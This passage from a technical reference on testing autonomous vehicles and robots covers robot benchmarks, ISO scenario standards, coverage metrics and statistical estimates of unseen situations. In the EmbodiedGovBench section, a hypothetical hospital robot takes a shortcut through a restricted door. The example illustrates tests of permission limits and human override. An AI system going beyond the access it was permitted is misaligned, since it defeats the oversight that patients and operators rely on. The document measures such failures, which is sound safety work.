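Newer models have closed part of the gap. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% across all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without training on the variants. The best model without such training in the 2025 study reached 69.6%. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to the camera's view. It reached 66.0% with a changed starting pose, compared with 50.3% for UniVLA, the best model on that test in the 2025 study. The complete failures seen in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to current models, but a robot that fails one in five altered tasks is still far from ready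 for a hospital.

Developers can also train on the altered scenes. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes, keeping only successful ones. Training on them raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the robot's starting pose.

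*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes a version of the model fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Plus data. It scored 59.2% under the new benchmark's fixed changes, and a comparable version without that data scored 59.3%. Training on the first benchmark's variations seems to have produced no general robustness measurable on the second, even though the model had improved on nearly everything in the first. This is a fairly clear example of the difference between coverage and completeness.

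### Changes during the task, and several at once

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus make all their changes before the robot starts. A robot among people also has to cope with changes during the task, such as someone moving the cup it is reaching for. LIBERO-Pro2.0 combines 22 changes made beforehand with 20 disturbances during the task, including moved objects, sudden obstacles, dropped camera frames and delays. Across 17 models tested on eight tasks, success rates fell from between 63.8% and 98.5% without disturbances to between 35.3% and 81.8% with the disturbances during the task, an average drop of 26.5 percentage points.

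Good results when conditions change before a run don't reliably predict good results when they change during it. LingBot-VA, the best model under disturbances, succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the place where it had to put the object had moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the run. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came midway. This may be because the robot had already done the part of the task that depended most on the camera by the time the change came.

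Situations in the long tail often combine several oddities, so it matters whether a model that copes with each one alone also copes with them together. Let $s_{00}$ be its success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If the changes did their damage independently, one would expect

$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \times \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

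If two changes act independently, and one leaves 80% of the successes and the other 70%, together they should leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on every pair among six kinds of change, with 2,000 runs per condition, using a covariance that amounts to the same comparison. The pairs consistently did worse than independence predicts, so multiplying the results of single-change tests would overestimate success under combined changes.

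*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that five models each succeeded in about 70% or more of runs when certain changes were made one at a time, but in only 9% to 13% under three particular combinations. These figures deserve some suspicion because there are only eight tasks, and one eighth is 12.5%. Five very different models landing near that number may mean that one task stayed easy while the combination made the other seven close to impossible for any model. The researchers carefully checked whether tasks remained feasible, but they seem to have done so only for the single changes.

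All the LIBERO variants take place at a simulated table with nobody nearby. They score only success or failure, so a robot that stops safely gets the same zero as one that sweeps a glass onto the floor. Their designers also chose the changes without data on how often each one happens in a home or a hospital, so an average over them doesn't estimate the failure rate in any real setting.

### Real robots, recovery and human override

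Two services, RoboArena and RoboChallenge, test models on physical robots. RoboArena began in 2025 as a network of seven academic institutions using DROID's hardware. Its evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks. An evaluator runs two models on the same task without knowing which is which and records which did better, and the organisers compute a ranking from many comparisons. RoboChallenge, also from 2025, hosts the robots itself and lets developers run their models on them remotely. Its first benchmark, Table30, instead has 30 fixed tabletop tasks.

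RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own tasks and environments, which makes it more likely that a model will be tested on something its developer did not prepare for. But it produces a ranking, and the better of two models may still be dangerous. RoboChallenge gives every model the same tasks, which makes scores easier to compare, but developers can prepare for a fixed public list. Physical trials are slow, which keeps samples small. RoboArena's initial study had a little over 600 comparisons among seven models, or fewer than 30 for each pair if spread evenly. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

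Success rates reveal little about what a robot does after something goes wrong. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares three simple responses to a disturbance with letting the robot carry on. Pausing raised the success rate of four out of five models by 19 to 28 points, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered the average success rate of all five models, by 17 to 41 points. Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference for four models but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 32 points. Even pausing, which sounds like a safe default, therefore needs testing on each model.

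Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose tests of whether people can keep a robot under control. The tests ask whether the robot

- uses only the capabilities it has permission to use,
- keeps to its rules when sensors or other conditions deteriorate,
- recovers from failures safely, without spreading the trouble,
- still follows its rules in a new setting,
- keeps working properly after a software upgrade,
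- lets a person take over quickly, and
- leaves a log of what happened and on whose authority.

A hospital robot that takes a short cut through a restricted door would pass an ordinary delivery test but fail the first of these. For human override, one proposed measure is the time from the robot's request for help to the person's intervention. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a way to measure it would be useful. Qin and colleagues offer the benchmark as an initial framework of scenario templates and measures. It grew out of their own design for modular robot software, most of which had not been peer reviewed. The benchmark may be harder to apply to a robot controlled by a single neural network, because such a robot has no separate capabilities to permit or forbid.

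Benchmarks also tend to leave out the human help that keeps a robot running. Ando describes a robot with few reported collisions because a trained engineer keeps restarting it. He proposes that every robotics paper include a short card stating the number of trials, the human interventions, the set-up time and the known exclusions, with "not measured" written for any item that wasn't measured. The card would take researchers very little effort, and it would show an auditor which claims have no evidence.

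### Who checks the generated tests?

When there are too few staged scenes, software can generate more. LIBERO-Plus produced its 10,030 variants largely automatically, and other benchmark builders now use language models to propose tasks, build scenes, run trial solutions and revise what fails. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* and conclude that automation often shifts effort from writing tasks to checking that each one is possible, that its success condition works, that no test material has leaked into training data, and that all of this still holds after the simulator changes. They add that a well-maintained benchmark built with older methods may be more reliable than a poorly audited one built by AI agents.

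Their comparison of the time and money required is qualitative, because few benchmark papers report hours or budgets. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is an exception. Its researchers reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks six times, watching two runs of each task per round, for a total of 19,776 videos and more than 82 hours of footage. They also made corrections and repeated runs between rounds. At the same rate, reviewing LIBERO-Plus would take about 500 hours. Reviewing every pair of LIBERO-Pro2.0's 42 changes on all 40 LIBERO tasks would take about 1,700 hours, not counting combinations of three changes.

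Skipping the review is risky because a broken task can look like a difficult one. Fei and colleagues sorted their tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four models succeeded. If a generated scene put the soup out of the arm's reach, all four would fail and the task would be placed in the hardest level, with the cases that matter most for studying rare failures. Lai and colleagues also recommend checking whether a benchmark covers the abilities it is meant to test or only the cases that were easiest to generate. For example, a new table texture is much easier to generate than a person who changes their mind while handing over a cup.

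## Stating the claim and measuring coverage against it

How much a set of tests has to cover depends on how the system will be used. A hundred recorded lane closures might be plenty for a trial of ten cars on one freeway, but far too few for thousands of cars across a country. The developer therefore has to state the deployment claim before anyone can measure coverage, because the claim determines which situations the tests must include.

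### The deployment claim

A testable claim names the software version, the place and conditions, the number of units and the promised behaviour. An invented example is "Version 8.2 does not enter closed lanes when running in up to 4,000 cars on the freeways of one county, at up to 65 mph, by day or night, with no snow or standing water."

The version matters because test results apply only to the software that produced them. If a developer has 500 recordings of lane closures, it still has them after a software update, but it has no results for the new version until it runs that version on them. Anyone reporting a coverage figure should therefore state whether it describes the data or the tests run on a particular version.

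The number of units matters because a larger fleet meets rare situations more often. Suppose the software mishandles one kind of closure, which a car meets once in ten million miles. Ten cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would meet it about once in 20 years. Four thousand such cars, together driving about as far as Waymo's fleet does now, would meet it about 20 times a year. A regulator might reasonably accept the gap in a small trial and refuse it in a large deployment, even though the software and the tests are the same.

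*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with people who test self-driving systems at nine companies. It proposes a testing process that begins with the safety claim, so that engineers choose tests for the evidence they need rather than starting from an arbitrary collection of test cases.

### Turning an ODD into a list

The conditions in the claim make up the ODD. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) help to turn an ODD into a list that people can count. In ISO 34503, ISO (2023) sets out a tree of attributes with three main branches:

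- scenery, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures,
- environmental conditions, such as weather, particles in the air, light and data connections, and
- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

The developer states which attributes the ODD includes, which it excludes and which it allows only under certain conditions. The boundaries should be objective, so "up to 5 mm of rain an hour" is better than "light rain".

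The companion standard, ISO 34504 (ISO, 2024), provides tags that add detail to a scenario's category. It applies to vehicles that drive themselves, from those that may call on a person to take over to those that could drive anywhere. For example, a recording of a van moving into the car's lane on a wet evening would belong to the category "cut-in", with tags for the van, the rain and the fading light.

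Shared tags also let developers search one another's data. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that connects separate scenario databases so that users can search them all for scenarios matching an ODD. Because the databases come from different sources, combining them should fill some gaps. A related project, SYNERGIES, is developing ways to measure how well the combined collection covers an ODD.

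Both standards are for road vehicles, so the maker of a hospital robot has to find or write another list.

ISO 34503 has a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the real conditions in the place of deployment, and ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD will cover all of them. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback, such as pulling over, for when it leaves its ODD. Developers should also test some scenarios outside the ODD. If the ODD excludes standing water, for example, the tests should still include flooded streets, to check whether the vehicle detects the water and stops.

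The standard requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, but it doesn't cover test procedures. De Gelder and colleagues provide coverage metrics that quantify this comparison, but they leave it to future research to measure how much of the target domain an ODD covers.

### Two kinds of coverage and two of completeness

When scenarios come from recorded driving, information can go missing between the road and the recording, and again between the recording and the list of scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish four questions accordingly:

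| | Coverage | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: compared with the ODD | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD? | Do the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD? |
| Type II: compared with the recordings | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the driving data? | Do the collected scenarios describe all relevant details in the driving data? |

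In freeway construction, for example, each measure can be low for a different reason. Type I coverage is low if the ODD includes night driving but every recorded closure was in daytime. Type I completeness is low if the cameras never captured the hand signals of the officer directing traffic. If the cameras did capture an officer, but no scenario includes that part of the recording, type II coverage is low. If a scenario does include it, but the description omits the hand signals, type II completeness is low.

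"Completeness" has a narrower meaning in this table than elsewhere in this reference. Here it concerns details missing from data and descriptions, not conditions missing from the list. De Gelder and colleagues offer formulas only for coverage and leave completeness for later work, which is understandable because unrecorded details are hard to count.

### 100% coverage on German motorways

Their metric for type I coverage starts from a list of $T$ tags and $K$ scenario categories. $N_{ij}$ is the number of collected scenarios in category $j$ that carry tag $i$, and $n$ is the number of examples that the assessor wants of each combination:

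$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\min(n, N_{ij})}{n}.$$

Coverage can be calculated from a grid with a row for each tag and a column for each category. Each cell gets one point per example, up to a maximum of $n$, and coverage is the total number of points divided by the maximum possible. The cap prevents 100,000 examples of a common combination from making up for a shortage of examples of a rare one.

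De Gelder and colleagues tried the formula on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated car. A program then found 237,497 scenarios in ten categories. The largest category, in which the car ahead cruises, has 102,308 scenarios, and the smallest, in which the automated car merges into an occupied lane, has 819. The 18 tags describe the surrounding vehicles: whether they are cars or trucks, where they are, whether they are much faster or slower, and what they are doing. With ten categories and 18 tags, the grid has 180 cells.

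The smallest cell contains 12 scenarios, so every cell is full at $n = 10$. The other figures below follow from the published counts.

| Examples wanted per cell ($n$) | Points available | Points missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 3,600 | 23 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 18,000 | 612 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 180,000 | 21,308 | 88.2% |

The same data can thus give 100% or 88% coverage, depending on the $n$ that the assessor chooses. De Gelder and colleagues point to other statistical methods for choosing $n$, but as long as no cell is empty, a developer can report full coverage by picking the largest $n$ that gives 100%.

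The average also hides where the data are thin. Only four cells have fewer than 20 scenarios, and in all four the automated car is changing lanes while another vehicle is beside it or also changing lanes. These are probably among the more dangerous situations on a motorway, because both vehicles may be heading for the same gap. An assessor who sees only "99.4%" would miss this, so it's worth asking for the full grid.

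Some cells fill automatically. Every scenario in which the car ahead brakes has a vehicle in front, so the "vehicle in front" tag adds no information in that category. Other cells may stay nearly empty for good reasons. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of cut-ins, which are far less likely on single-lane roads than on wider ones. A score below 100% therefore doesn't always mean that more data is needed, and someone has to review the empty cells to decide whether it is.

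None of the 18 tags covers pedestrians or weather. If an assessor added a "pedestrian" tag and no scenario carried it, coverage at $n = 10$ would fall from 100% to 94.7%. If tags for rain, snow, fog, darkness and roadworks were also added and no scenario carried them, it would fall to 75%, even though the recordings hadn't changed. Pedestrians can be relevant even on a motorway, for example when a driver gets out of a broken-down car. The formula measures coverage only of the categories someone has listed, a limitation of tag-based methods that *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) also notes.

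This weakness is hard to separate from what makes the metric useful. De Gelder and colleagues follow a 2015 University of York report, which argued that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. That rules out counting miles driven, which have no maximum, or individual scenarios, which are practically infinite in number. The list has to be finite for 100% to be achievable, so somebody has to decide what to include.

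### Coverage of the recordings

De Gelder and colleagues check whether the categories miss anything in the recordings by calculating the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. In highD, the ten categories covered about 75% of the recorded time. In the remaining quarter, either no surrounding vehicle matched any of the descriptions or the road around the car was empty. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under test) would raise coverage to 100%.

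The new category fills a real gap, since an automated car should also drive sensibly on an open road. But coverage improved because the leftover time was given a category, and a much vaguer category would have improved it as much. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment of any drive. Those categories would give no information about a car swerving across three lanes.

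The new category would also lower the other metric slightly. Its scenarios have no vehicle in front of the car, so none of them can carry the tag "same lane in front", and one cell of the enlarged grid would always be empty. More generally, de Gelder and colleagues warn that describing the recordings thoroughly takes many categories, some with few examples, which makes it harder to fill every cell.

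Another metric measures the share of surrounding vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and within ten metres ahead. Vehicles two lanes away never had a main part, and only one of the ten categories gives a main part to a vehicle that may stay behind the car throughout. Unlike the 75% figure, these results show which vehicles the list neglects, so an assessor worried about a speeding driver coming up from behind would learn that the categories need extending.

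These metrics also depend on correct detection. If the program wrongly labels ordinary driving as cut-ins, more of the recording counts as covered, which raises the score.

### Combinations of conditions

The highD grid pairs each tag with each category, but it doesn't show whether two tags occur together. A dataset could include many closures at night and many in the rain but none on a rainy night. Combinations matter because failures often come from them. In tests by Fei and colleagues, for example, robot arms did worse under pairs of changes than their results under single changes would suggest.

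The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If each of $n$ features can be present or absent, there are $2^n$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) shortens the list by arranging features in a tree that rules out some impossible combinations, such as changing lanes on a road with only one lane. The paper calls each remaining combination a scenario class.

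They then ran 100 simulated drives of five minutes each with random maps, weather and times of day, and up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. By analysing each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle, they obtained 1,104 hours of driving, cut into 113,767 segments. Coverage depended heavily on how many features they combined:

| Features combined | Share of classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
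| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Other road users and what they do | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

The same recordings therefore support a report of full coverage or of 26%, depending on which features are counted. The simulation had produced every combination of road features after about 12,000 segments, long before it ended, but 3,702 combinations of all features were still missing at the end. More driving would have added new combinations slowly. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed combinations accounted for about three quarters of the segments.

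A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long for anyone to examine. Schallau and colleagues instead looked for pairs of features that never occurred together. They found only five, few enough for an engineer to investigate each one. The five included overtaking with a lane change and a stop sign with heavy traffic. It seems odd that no car overtook and changed lanes in the same segment. Perhaps the simulated drivers never do this, or the program's definition of overtaking excludes it.

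*Pairwise coverage* makes this kind of check systematic by measuring the share of possible pairs that the tests contain. Twenty features with two values each have only 760 pairs of values, and every scenario contains 190 of them. A modest number of well-chosen tests can therefore cover them all. With three features, four tests are enough:

| Test | Rain | Night | Lane closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
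| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

For any two columns, all four combinations of yes and no appear, so pairwise coverage is 100%, but no test has a closed lane on a rainy night. An assessor who accepts pairwise coverage assumes that a system which handles every pair of conditions will usually handle three together. That assumption may be sensible when the alternative is a million tests, but the developer should state it and check it on a sample of larger combinations.

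*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulators that learn to imitate the road, combines single and pairwise coverage in one figure:

$$\text{Cov} = \alpha \sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}.$$

Here $\text{Cov}_d$ is the share of listed values in dimension $d$ that the tests contain, the weights $w_d$ add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between single values and pairs. The dimensions include the driving conditions, the interaction between road users, the level of risk and the way the system failed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a test set that covers all single values but only 40% of the pairs would score 70%, the same as one that covers 70% of each, so a developer should publish the parts as well as the total. A system that never fails can't fill the cells for different kinds of failure, so including the failure dimension would lower the coverage of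 its tests.

Tests need to contain combinations of conditions in representative proportions, as well as cover them. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a two-step procedure that follows European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance for aircraft. Engineers first check whether simulated near-collisions reflect the distribution of conditions in the ODD, and add data where they don't. They check for missing combinations second, because adding data would change the mix of combinations and invalidate an earlier check.

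None of these methods establishes how many combinations are enough. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found combinatorial testing lacks a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

### Labelling 90,000 scenes

Every formula so far depends on correctly labelled scenarios. Labelling a scene by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. At that rate, labelling Nuro's 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, would take 15,000 to 22,500 hours.

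Their list comes from a large American study of human drivers, which classified *conflicts*, meaning situations with a raised risk of a crash. Yildiz and colleagues used four of its six groups, covering conflicts between vehicles that travel in the same direction, meet head-on, turn or cross. They left out the group in which a single vehicle leaves the road, which includes conflicts such as loss of grip on a bend. They count 68 types of conflict in the four groups, but the numbers in their table add up to 75. A dataset with examples of 68 types would therefore have 100% coverage on the first count and 91% on the second.

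Yildiz and colleagues first labelled 10,000 random scenes with a mostly automatic annotation program designed by experts. They used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which takes five to eight frames from a scene and outputs yes or no for each type of conflict. This model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. Finally, they trained a much smaller model, SCOUT, to reproduce the larger model's labels from data that the car's perception software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the larger model, and would label all 90,000 scenes in about eight days on one graphics card.

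On the 2,000 scenes held back for testing, the larger model had an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. (F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when a model makes no errors.) SCOUT found 79% of the conflicts, and 82% of the labels it assigned were right. Yildiz and colleagues call the reference labels "human", but they were mostly automatic, so the scores largely measure agreement between one program and another.

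The scores are also a poor measure of performance on rare conflicts. Yildiz and colleagues report that 45 of the 68 types were unbalanced by more than 70 to 30. That would mean the other 23 each appeared in roughly 30% to 70% of the scenes, which is common even among scenes selected for being interesting. The published scores are averages over broad groups, so a model could score well while missing most examples of the rarest types.

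Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 10 of the 90,000 scenes. A labelling model with SCOUT's recall would find about eight of them. If it also wrongly applied the label to one in a thousand of the other scenes, it would add about 90 false examples. The total of about 98 would fill a cell at $n = 20$, even though the dataset contains only 10 real examples, half the number required. A person could check those 98 scenes in about 20 hours, which is far more practical than checking all 90,000. Automatic labelling therefore looks most useful for finding candidates and common types, with human review for cells that are nearly empty.

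SCOUT relies on the car's own perception data, so, like Waymo's automated search, it may miss objects that the car fails to recognise.

### Two robots with the same score

A high coverage figure means that the tests include many kinds of situation, but the results may still not be enough to decide whether to deploy the system. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) defines a benchmark as *claim-complete* if any two systems with the same benchmark evidence warrant the same deployment decision.

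Let $S$ be the set of systems under consideration. The benchmark assigns evidence $E(s)$ to each system $s$, for instance a success rate, and $D(s)$ is the right decision about that system, such as "approve" or "refuse". The benchmark is claim-complete if there is a rule $\phi$ that goes from evidence to decision and is right for every system:

$$D = \phi \circ E, \qquad \text{that is, } D(s) = \phi(E(s)) \text{ for every } s \text{ in } S.$$

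Two invented hospital robots, A and B, each complete 950 of 1,000 deliveries. When A fails, it stops at the side of the corridor and calls for help. When B fails, it keeps driving and sometimes hits a bed. A hospital should approve A and refuse B. If the benchmark records only the success rate, then $E(A) = E(B) = 0.95$, and any rule based on that number must approve both robots or refuse both, so the benchmark isn't claim-complete for this decision.

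Any statistic calculated from the 950 successes, such as a confidence interval, will be the same for both robots. To tell them apart, the hospital needs a record of what each robot did in its 50 failed deliveries. It could get this by adding one column to the test report, without running new tests. The LIBERO benchmarks also don't record how a robot failed, because they score only success or failure.

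A test set can have either coverage or claim-completeness without the other. Even if the two robots had been tested with every listed kind of corridor, lift and obstacle, their scores would still not be enough to make the decision. A test set without snow could be claim-complete for a robot that never goes outdoors.

Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on data from toxicology, materials science and handwritten digit classification, not on robots or vehicles. They grouped candidates with identical evidence and checked whether the right decision differed within each group. For chemical compounds in the Tox21 dataset, for example, they used the results of seven laboratory toxicity tests as the benchmark and an eighth to determine the right decision. The right decision differed within 97.9% of the groups.

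They also tried a cautious policy that decides immediately only when the evidence has been reliable and otherwise performs the missing measurement. It reduced wrong decisions on Tox21 from 1.19% to 0.027%. But it decided only 0.66% of the compounds immediately and sent the rest for measurement, so most of the improvement came from measuring the answer. For robots, the missing measurement may be dangerous or very slow, as when the decision depends on how often a robot injures people over several years.

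Applying the definition to embodied AI raises two further problems. The Tox21 dataset gives the right decision for each compound, so anyone can look for mixed groups. Nobody has such a table for robots, because the purpose of the assessment is to find out which ones are safe. The definition also covers every system in $S$. If $S$ includes all imaginable software, it nearly always contains a system that behaves perfectly in the tests and badly elsewhere, so almost no benchmark is claim-complete. Mansouri and Arai allow trusted constraints to narrow $S$. A developer might limit it to systems whose emergency stop works independently of the learned software, but would then need separate evidence to justify that constraint.

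An assessor can still use the definition as a practical check by trying to describe two systems that would produce the same test report but deserve different decisions. If this is easy, as it is with the two hospital robots, the description usually shows which measurement to add.

### How companies decide

Song and colleagues interviewed nine company practitioners working in six countries. The practitioners could describe ways to extend a collection of scenarios, such as adding recordings from the road or generating new combinations with AI, but they had no established method for telling when coverage is sufficient and could not say when generated scenarios were realistic enough.

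The practitioners combine several criteria. Some compare results with requirements written before the tests. Others use coverage figures, certification tests or comparisons with human drivers. One described releasing a system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear. Time and money also influence how much they test. One practitioner organised the evidence into a safety case but still found it hard to define "safe enough" in its top-level claim.

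Nine interviews are too few to establish how common any of these practices is. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts and relied on what interviewees told them without inspecting the companies' tests. No interviewee was based in the United States, where Waymo operates. Still, most of the companies were large manufacturers, so at least one of the nine would probably have mentioned a standard method for judging coverage if one were in wide use.

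Two practitioners described waiting until they had enough driving data and the system kept behaving as expected as the miles accumulated. This makes sense for common situations but gives only weak evidence about rare ones. A fleet that drives a million miles has about a 90% chance of never meeting a kind of closure that occurs once in ten million miles.

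## Estimating what has not yet been seen

A developer can calculate how many miles its cars must drive to have a good chance of meeting a kind of road closure that occurs once in ten million miles. It is harder to estimate how often the cars will meet kinds of situation that nobody has thought of. A method from wartime codebreaking gives a useful estimate if someone notices when a situation is new.

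### How long to wait for a rare category

Suppose that each recorded situation is an independent draw from the same urn, and that a category has probability $p$ of turning up in any one draw. The chance that it doesn't turn up is $1-p$ for one draw and $(1-p)^n$ for $n$ draws. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

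The approximation works for small $p$ because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The closure that occurs once in ten million miles therefore takes about 30 million miles to find, which Waymo's fleet drives in under two months. A hospital robot that makes 15 trips a day would need five and a half years to have a 95% chance of meeting something that happens on one trip in 10,000. Twenty-five such robots would need 80 days, if their hospitals are similar enough for the data to be pooled.

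The rule also works backwards. If a category hasn't turned up in $n$ draws, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below $3/n$. (The University of York applies the same arithmetic to collisions, where a claim of 3.85 million km between collisions takes 11.6 million km without one.)

The bound applies to one category at a time. In the invented long tail described earlier, 5,000 rare kinds of situation each occurred once in ten million miles. After 30 million miles, a fleet would have a 95% chance of having met any particular kind, but it would still not have met about 250 of the 5,000. It would have to drive about 115 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting them all.

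### The coupon collector

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, wanted a rule for when to stop collecting driving data. They treat the search for scenario types as a *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many football stickers a collector must buy, at random, to own every player. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
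2. Add one hypothetical type that nobody has discovered, with a chosen probability $p_{\text{new}}$, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, $S$, within which 95% of the simulated collections were complete.

If the developer has more than $S$ recordings and no new type has turned up, it can stop. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer has 50,000 recordings of motorway driving in 45 types. For $p_{\text{new}} = 0.0001$ and a stricter confidence of 99%, $S$ is 46,561, so the developer has enough recordings.

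If a scenario type has a probability of 0.0001 or more, a developer with 50,000 recordings had at least a 99% chance of seeing it. Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no undiscovered type this frequent exists, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports. If traffic contained 100 types with a probability of 0.0001 each, there would be a 49% chance that the recordings lacked at least one.

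In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues tried the method in 2025 on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They derived the categories from the data instead of writing a list. They trained a neural network to compress three seconds of movement, for one vehicle and up to eight neighbours, into a short code. The network then assigns each code to the nearest of a fixed number of typical codes, which serve as the categories. They trained versions with 64, 128 and 256 available categories, and the largest version used 253 of its 256.

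The table gives the number of recordings needed for 95% confidence. The first row comes from the formula for a single category. The 30 invented city types include 15 very rare ones.

| Categories | $p_{\text{new}} = 0.001$ | $p_{\text{new}} = 0.0001$ | $p_{\text{new}} = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, new category only | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 15 motorway types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
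| Hauer and colleagues, 45 motorway types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 30 city types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 categories | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 128 categories | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 253 categories | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 recordings. For $p_{\text{new}} = 0.001$, that is more than twice what the method requires with 64 categories, but only a third of what it requires with 128. (The two motorway figures in the last column that exceed 330,000 are probably a slip, since a hypothetical type that is far rarer than all the others should give almost exactly the formula's 299,572.)

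### Does the number of categories matter?

Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known types hardly affects the result. Roßberg and colleagues found that more categories require more data, and they state that this contradicts the earlier finding. The two results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. After $n$ draws, the probability that every category has appeared is approximately

$$P(\text{all seen}) \approx \prod_j \left(1 - e^{-n p_j}\right).$$

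Common categories contribute factors very close to 1, so the rarest ones determine the result. In the motorway examples of Hauer and colleagues, the hypothetical type was the rarest, and adding 30 types that were more common made no difference. In their city example, some known types had probabilities below 0.001, and the requirement rose to 46,007. Hauer and colleagues note this and limit their conclusion to cases in which the new type is the rarest.

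Dividing the same recordings among more categories leaves some with very few examples. A category with a single example among 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, so the $3/p$ rule requires about 29,500 recordings. This is so close to 29,986 that one such category probably explains most of the jump between 64 and 128 categories. Two such categories would require about 36,000 recordings, close to the figure for 253 categories. In the last column, where the hypothetical category is rarer than any in the data, all three versions need about 300,000, as Hauer and colleagues would predict.

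The number of categories still matters indirectly. Roßberg and colleagues recommend choosing a $p_{\text{new}}$ smaller than the probability of any known category, and dividing the categories more finely lowers that limit.

A fresh collection would need 29,986 recordings to include every category again, even though the developer already has an example of each. That figure is more useful for planning a separate test set that should contain every known category. A developer who only wants to check whether an unseen category with probability 0.001 exists needs 2,995 recordings, however finely the remaining categories are divided.

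Roßberg and colleagues also warn that their figures are approximate, because they calculated that the method needed trillions of simulations and capped the number at 100,000. The warning is probably overcautious. Hauer and colleagues allowed an error of 1% of the average result, but Roßberg and colleagues appear to have allowed an error of only 0.01 draws, which is far stricter. With a 1% error, about 38,000 simulations would be enough even in the worst case.

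A bigger problem seems to be that they balanced the recordings so that keeping lane, changing left and changing right each made up about a third. Lane changes are much rarer than that on a motorway, so a category's share of this dataset isn't its probability on the road. A developer who wants to know how many kilometres to drive would have to calculate the shares from unbalanced recordings.

### Counting the categories seen once

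The coupon collector's method requires the developer to guess how rare the missing category is. Alan Turing and Irving Good found a method that does not need this guess. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) dates it to their work in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Good published it in 1953.

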